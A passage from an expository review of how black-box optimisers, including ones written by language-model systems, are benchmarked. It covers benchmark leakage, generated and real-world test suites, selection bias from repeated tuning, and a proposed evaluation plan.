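The evidence of transfer is that HADA's optimiser, without retraining, beat three other learned methods on a drone path planning benchmark and three further BBOB settings. The drone problems were not used to guide the search, so they test generalisation more fairly than the 16 functions do. But the comparison leaves out DE and SHADE, the classical methods that held up best outside BBOB in Ma and colleagues' study. HADA reran its search for problems with constraints or several objectives, so its good results there show that the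 system can adapt, but not that a single optimiser transfers.

HADA's first prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Pro names BBOB as the test suite and recommends trying CMA-ES, SHADE and other established optimisers. It also warns against small parameter changes, citing earlier experiments in which they had not helped. By the end of the search, the instructions included a nearly complete CMA-ES program. The paper's subtitle describes the optimiser as evolving "from zero", which is true at most of the starting code. The outcome does not depend on one language model, however, since four others, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4, reached between 0.952 and 0.962.

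### Hiding the name of the suite

Huang and colleagues object that putting problem names in prompts breaks the rules of black-box optimisation, where the user may know little beyond the number of variables and their limits. Their system, BAG, never names the suite or the function. It starts from the code of five well-known optimisers, including CMA-ES and differential evolution, and returns to one of them every ten steps. BAG had the best average rank among seven code-writing systems on BBOB with each of three language models.

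Even without the benchmark's name, a model may recognise BBOB because the prompt still describes noiseless continuous functions on a search space from −5 to 5. The random-search program given to the rival systems as an example also reads the function's optimum value from the benchmark software and stops when it reaches that value. A generated program could use the optimum value to calculate exactly how far its best result is from the optimum, but a practical problem would not supply it.

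The example programs also contain knowledge about BBOB, since people have tuned and compared such optimisers on it for years. When Huang and colleagues removed the best of the five, the results became much worse. This is a sensible way to use past research, but it makes BBOB a poor benchmark for measuring what the language model adds. The final test used 20 new instances of each function, but that function had already guided the search for its optimiser. As with leave-instance-out tests of algorithm selectors, success on this test is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar functions.

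### BLADE's criticisms and test design

van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BLADE*, present a benchmark built for code-writing systems. Some of their criticisms of current suites are familiar: BBOB leaves the status of its search box unclear, its optima vary too little in position, and models trained on it generalise poorly to the CEC suites, which training on blends of its functions may not solve. They add that in bin packing (fitting items into as few containers as possible), standard test sets seem too easy. Most of the rules that language models found there worked only on some kinds of instance, while simple traditional rules were more consistent.

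The proposed tests measure separate capabilities instead of relying on one overall score. To test generalisation, a system develops its optimiser on 20 blended functions, and testers evaluate the result on 50 others. The optima lie at random positions across the search box, so a program cannot succeed by remembering a position or starting in a favourable place. To test specialisation, the system works on a few instances of one function or group of functions, and testers evaluate the result on new instances of the same kind. A third test checks whether the language model can use a written description of the landscape.

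The design uses different functions to guide the search and to measure the result, which HADA apparently did not do. But both sets are blends of the same 24 BBOB functions, and random positions do not prevent a language model from recalling which optimisers work well on those functions.

In BLADE's first trial of specialisation, van Stein and colleagues gave four language models the names of functions, such as "Separable Ellipsoidal Function", and compared the optimisers they wrote. Gemini 2.0 Flash was significantly better than the others in two of ten cases. Because every prompt included the function's name, the trial could not show whether the name helped. Running the same models without the name would show whether it did, and giving them a false name would show whether they were responding to the landscape or to what they had read about the function.

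For practical problems, van Stein and colleagues recommend developing optimisers on small, quick versions and testing them on larger ones. BLADE includes photonics problems, such as designing layered mirrors and solar cells, where the larger versions have more variables and take much longer to evaluate. An engineer could use such a test to learn whether an optimiser developed on a small mirror is still worth running on a large one, even if the same optimiser would fail at planning a drone's path.

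## Test designs that make fitting to the benchmark harder

A split between development and test functions, like BLADE's, is useful only if there are enough functions to divide, they resemble problems that people need to solve, and researchers do not consult the test set so often that they start fitting to it too. Generators supply more functions, engineering collections supply more realistic ones, and hidden problems limit how often researchers can consult the test set. Testing on a broad range of suites reduces the influence of any single one.

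### Generated function families

A generator can supply new functions for every test, so nobody can tune an optimiser to a fixed list. *MA-BBOB* gives this formula for blending BBOB's functions:

f(x) = R⁻¹(Σᵢ wᵢ × Rᵢ(Fᵢ(x − x_opt + oᵢ) − Fᵢ(oᵢ)))

Here Fᵢ is one of the 24 functions, oᵢ is the position of its minimum and wᵢ is its weight. The generator draws the blend's minimum, x_opt, from anywhere in the search box and shifts every function so that its minimum lies there. The other two functions put the errors on a common scale:

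Rᵢ(e) = (max(log₁₀ e, −8) + 8)/Sᵢ and R⁻¹(r) = 10^(10r − 8)

Each Sᵢ is a fixed number between 9.0 and 20.4. For example, a blend might give equal weight to the sphere (S = 11.0) and the rotated ellipsoid (S = 17.4). At a point where their errors are 1 and 10,000, the rescaled errors are 0.73 and 0.69, and the blend's value is about 0.12. In a plain average of the original errors, the ellipsoid would account for 99.99% of the value.

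To choose the weights, the generator draws 24 random numbers between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.85 from each and sets negative results to zero. This leaves an average of 3.6 functions in each blend. If fewer than two would remain, the generator lowers the 0.85 threshold to keep two.

*MA-BBOB* tested five optimisers on 1,000 blends and found much the same overall ranking as on the original functions. The main exception was Cobyla, which fits linear models to the objective and came last on more than 80% of the blends. The similarity is reassuring for users of BBOB, because it shows that the order of these optimisers did not depend on its 24 particular functions, but it also makes it less clear how much the blends add.

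Many blends have similar landscape features, and most features vary less across the blends than across BBOB. No blend resembles the linear slope, and landscapes with little global structure are very unlikely. Mixing explains much of this, because twelve of the 24 functions have many valleys and a random blend of four includes at least one of them about 95% of the time. Placing the minimum anywhere in the box can also make different functions look more alike, because it can push much of a function's original landscape outside the box.

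An optimiser can also exploit the formula. Every blend has the same lowest value, 10⁻⁸, so an optimiser could use that value to decide when to stop or restart. Adding a random constant to each function would prevent this.

In *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks*, Mizuta, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) aim directly for diverse landscapes. Each landscape consists of Gaussian peaks, 50 per variable, and its value at any point is the height of the tallest peak there. A peak's centre is a local optimum unless another peak is taller at that point. They can therefore list every local optimum and map the local optima network without running a search.

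A program then varies the heights and widths of the peaks and favours landscapes whose networks differ from those it has already found. Mizuta and colleagues divided the possible combinations of two network features into 900 cells. Starting from random landscapes, the program filled 20% to 40% of the cells, depending on the number of variables. When they added three hand-made landscapes to the starting set, it filled more than 80%, so human choices accounted for much of the diversity.

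The network features predicted how often CMA-ES and differential evolution found the optimum, with an R² between 0.64 and 0.94. R² may be lower on unfamiliar landscapes. The program creates new landscapes by slightly changing earlier ones, so a random split probably puts very similar landscapes in both the training and test sets. All 10,020 landscapes from one run also share the same peak centres. An optimiser that had memorised the centres could solve any of these landscapes in 50 evaluations per variable, a twentieth of the budget. A tester can prevent this by drawing new centres for the test set.

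Skvorc, van Stein and colleagues (2026) consider blends too limited. In *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties*, they use LLaMEA to make a language model write test functions. The prompt specifies a property, such as many valleys or valleys of similar size. Models trained on BBOB's features then estimate whether each function has the property, and functions that resemble others in the population lose points.

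That estimate is a proxy, so Skvorc and colleagues checked it with a slower method that traces which valley each point leads to. Of the functions that the models predicted to have a large gap between the global and local optima, 30% had only a small gap. Raising the required score from 0.5 to 0.99 reduced this share to 12%, so stronger selection on the proxy improved the result here. The check covered only two-variable functions. Skvorc and colleagues have not yet compared their functions with blends or tested whether their functions improve algorithm selectors.

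### Problems drawn from practice

Even varied generated functions may differ from practical problems. Ivić, Družeta and Grbčić (2025), in *Randomness as Reference*, assembled 231 continuous problems with 3 to 58 variables. They count 117 as engineering problems, including airfoil design, water networks and structural frames, and 34 of these require a simulation. Another 90 are artificial functions from CEC 2014.

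Costs in such a collection have different units and ranges, so Ivić and colleagues score each result against random sampling. Let f_best be the best known value, f_mid the median value of a random point, and f_rs the median result of random search with the same budget as the optimiser. The score of a result f is

G = 1 − 2 × log(1 + (α − 1)ρ)/log α, where ρ = (f − f_best)/(f_mid − f_best)

They choose α so that random search scores 0. If ρ_rs is the value of ρ for random search, this gives α = ((1 − ρ_rs)/ρ_rs)². The best known solution then scores 1 and a typical random point scores −1. (When ρ_rs is almost exactly 0.5, the paper substitutes G = ρ, but the formula's limit is 1 − 2ρ.)

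Suppose the best known design costs 100, a typical random design costs 1,100, and random search usually finds a design that costs 200. Then ρ_rs is 0.1 and α is 81.

| Cost reached | 100 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score G | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.29 |

Ivić and colleagues ran 20 methods at least 100 times on each problem. L-SHADE did best overall, followed by CMA-ES. With ten runs per problem, L-SHADE scored above 0.9 on 55% of the problems, and the best group of five methods did so on 66%. The Grey Wolf Optimizer, a popular population-based method, did worse than random search on 23%. A local gradient-based method failed on many problems with several valleys but beat all the others on 16% of the problems, often by a small margin.

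L-SHADE won the 2014 CEC competition, and functions from that year's suite make up 39% of this collection, which favours it in the overall average. But it was also among the best on the shortest-path, water-network and frame-design problems, so its lead does not depend only on familiar functions.

The best possible value is unknown for many of the engineering problems. Ivić and colleagues note that even the best water network they found could probably be shorter, judging from its drawing. If someone found a design costing 90 in the example above, the score for a cost of 110 would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. A high score may mean only that every method missed the same better solution.

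Computing time also limits this kind of test. The study needed more than 460,000 runs, and Ivić and colleagues reduced the evaluation budget for the flow simulations to keep them feasible. The problem families differ in size, with 24 shortest-path problems but only five airfoil problems, so an optimiser can raise its average by doing well on one large family. All the variables are continuous, and penalties replace explicit constraints. The code is public, so researchers can tune their optimisers on these problems, as they can on BBOB.

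### How repeated selection inflates a score

Suppose 100 variants of an optimiser have the same average score over all problems of some kind, but each does better on some functions than on others. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each variant's scores vary between functions with a standard deviation of 0.2. If these variations are independent, a variant's average on 24 functions has a standard error of 0.2/√24, or 0.041. Because of the optimiser's curse, the highest of the 100 averages is typically 2.51 standard errors too high, so that variant appears 0.10 better than it is.

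| Variants tried | 24 functions | 231 functions | 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

Only new functions would expose this error, not new instances of the same 24 functions. On 24 new functions, the winner's expected advantage is zero, but the margin of error is about 0.08. A small held-out set can therefore hide a modest difference or suggest one that does not exist.

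A held-out set also becomes less useful each time it is reused. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest that had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Entrants never see private tasks, but they can keep whichever changes raise their score. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposes reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that entrants could still overfit this leaderboard severely when the test set was small.

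*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge, which tested optimisers on hidden tuning problems randomly divided into two sets of 60. Teams could submit up to five times a day and see their score on the first set. The organisers used the second set only for the final ranking, after submissions had closed. The submitted optimisers ran without internet access, and teams could not read the logs.

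Most teams kept their gains on the final set. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search and 23 beat TuRBO, the strongest method in the starter kit. This is direct evidence that teams can make real progress using a few dozen hidden problems. However, each set combined only six kinds of model, five datasets and two scoring measures, so its 60 problems were far from independent. Because the split was random, the result also applies only to further tuning problems of the same kind.

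### Does the evidence from image classification carry over?

Machine learning researchers have reused some test sets for years with less damage than the calculation might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

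Later models' gains were larger on the new test images than on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.1. One older CIFAR-10 model fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, while the best fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. If later models had improved mainly by fitting the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder, which lowered the absolute scores but preserved the ranking.

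*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a competition platform. Entrants saw their scores on a public part of the test set, while scores on a private part decided the winner. The two scores usually agreed closely, and even among the top entries the gap was typically under one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows contests with much larger gaps, but it selected some of them for that reason, so they are evidence that overfitting happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

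The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found are the cases most like optimiser suites. One contest had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. BBOB's instances are like those recordings, because even thousands of them come from only 24 functions. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, shows how a small test set can affect ranks. The leader on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private ones.

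Recht and colleagues' 10,000 new ImageNet images gave a margin of error of at most one percentage point. With the spread assumed in the calculation above, a suite would need about 1,500 independent functions to reach the same precision. Image collections also sample a large pool of photographs, whereas BBOB's designers chose its functions deliberately.

The evidence therefore supports trusting large differences between optimisers on a small suite more than small ones. The similar rankings on BBOB and its blends, and Bujok's results on real-world problems, also support this. But a new test set drawn from the same source does not test whether results hold on a different kind of problem. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that differences between training and test data may be a more pressing problem than reusing test data, which fits the evidence from algorithm selectors and learned optimisers.

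### Broad test batteries

A battery combines many test suites so that success on one counts for less in the overall result. Meunier and colleagues built OptimSuite, now part of the open-source platform Nevergrad. It covers discrete, continuous and noisy problems, including robot control, power systems and route planning. Each optimiser must run on every suite without special tuning, and the platform periodically reruns the tests and publishes the results.

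They used the battery to develop ABBO, a set of rules that chooses an optimiser from facts a user would know in advance. These include the number and type of variables, the budget, whether the evaluations are noisy and how many can run in parallel. For example, with more than seven variables and more than 6,000 evaluations, run one after another without noise, ABBO gives half the budget to CMA-ES and half to a local search. Meunier and colleagues state which suites they used for design, which for validation and which only for evaluation. Their published ranks give these totals:

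| Use of the suites | Suites | ABBO came first | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Validation | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Evaluation only | 6 | 2 | 3 |

ABBO did somewhat worse on suites that had not guided its design, as we would expect from overfitting. But there are too few suites to rule out other causes, and the number of competitors varied from 6 to 28. ABBO still finished in the top third on five of the six evaluation suites, which is better evidence that it is generally useful than its first places on the design suites.

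A developer could also use the facts that ABBO relies on to recognise a suite. The rocket problems have 26 variables and the power-system problems have 1,806 to 9,646, so rules based on the number of variables could apply only to them. ABBO's published rules use broad thresholds and seem unlikely to single out a suite. Test problems can also influence an algorithm through its older components. One set of real-world problems had already guided the design of Shiwa, ABBO's predecessor, so it was not a fresh test of ABBO. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that OptimSuite lacks truly hidden problems and suggest combining it with a competition that keeps its problems on a server.

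### An evaluation plan for a new optimiser

Suppose a team has designed an optimiser for continuous problems with 10 to 30 variables and a budget of 2,000 evaluations. The optimiser uses only comparisons between objective values, and the team wants to show that it outperforms L-SHADE and CMA-ES. Before the final tests, the team publishes the budget, the score, the rival optimisers and their settings, as AlgoPerf does with its workloads. The team also decides that a lead of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the smallest that matters.

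The team develops the optimiser on 200 MA-BBOB blends and records how many variants it tries. With 100 variants and the spread assumed earlier, luck alone would raise the winner's score by about 0.035. A lead of that size on the development set is no evidence of improvement, so the team freezes the code and runs these tests:

| Test | Result needed | Claim it would license |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each coordinate by a different random amount | Errors change little | The optimiser does not rely on a central optimum |
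| Stretch the objective values, as in the Rubber Ruler Test | The search path stays the same | The code really uses only comparisons |
| BBOB's ellipsoid with and without rotation | Similar runtimes | It can handle this ill-conditioned valley without separable variables |
| 1,000 new blends with random constants added | A lead of at least 0.035 | It is better on average on blends of BBOB functions |
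| Gaussian-peak landscapes with new centres | A clear lead | Its advantage extends beyond BBOB's formulas |
| The ten families in the 231-problem collection other than CEC 2014 | A better median score in at least nine | It is better on most of these families at this budget |
| An outside group's hidden problems, run once | A lead larger than the margin of error | It is likely to be better on further problems from the same source |

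On the 1,000 blends, the margin of error is about 0.012, so a lead of 0.035 would exceed the team's threshold of 0.02 by more than the margin of error. For the engineering problems, the team has to rerun random search with 2,000 evaluations, because the score depends on the budget. Counting wins by family prevents the 24 shortest-path problems from outweighing the five airfoils. If two optimisers were equally good and the families were independent, a given optimiser would have only about a 1% chance of winning at least nine of the ten families.

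The team runs a separate comparison with each rival and reports every result, including failures. If the optimiser wins on the blends but in only five of the ten families, the team can claim an advantage on blended BBOB functions but not on engineering problems. If the team then changes the code to improve results on the other five, those families become development problems, and the team needs new ones to test its next claim about engineering.

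An engineer with a single, computationally intensive design problem needs one more test. If a coarser simulation is available, the engineer can run the new optimiser and L-SHADE on it several times with the intended budget, then check a few of the resulting designs with the full simulation. If the new optimiser wins consistently, that would justify using it for that design, even if it lost on most of the blends.
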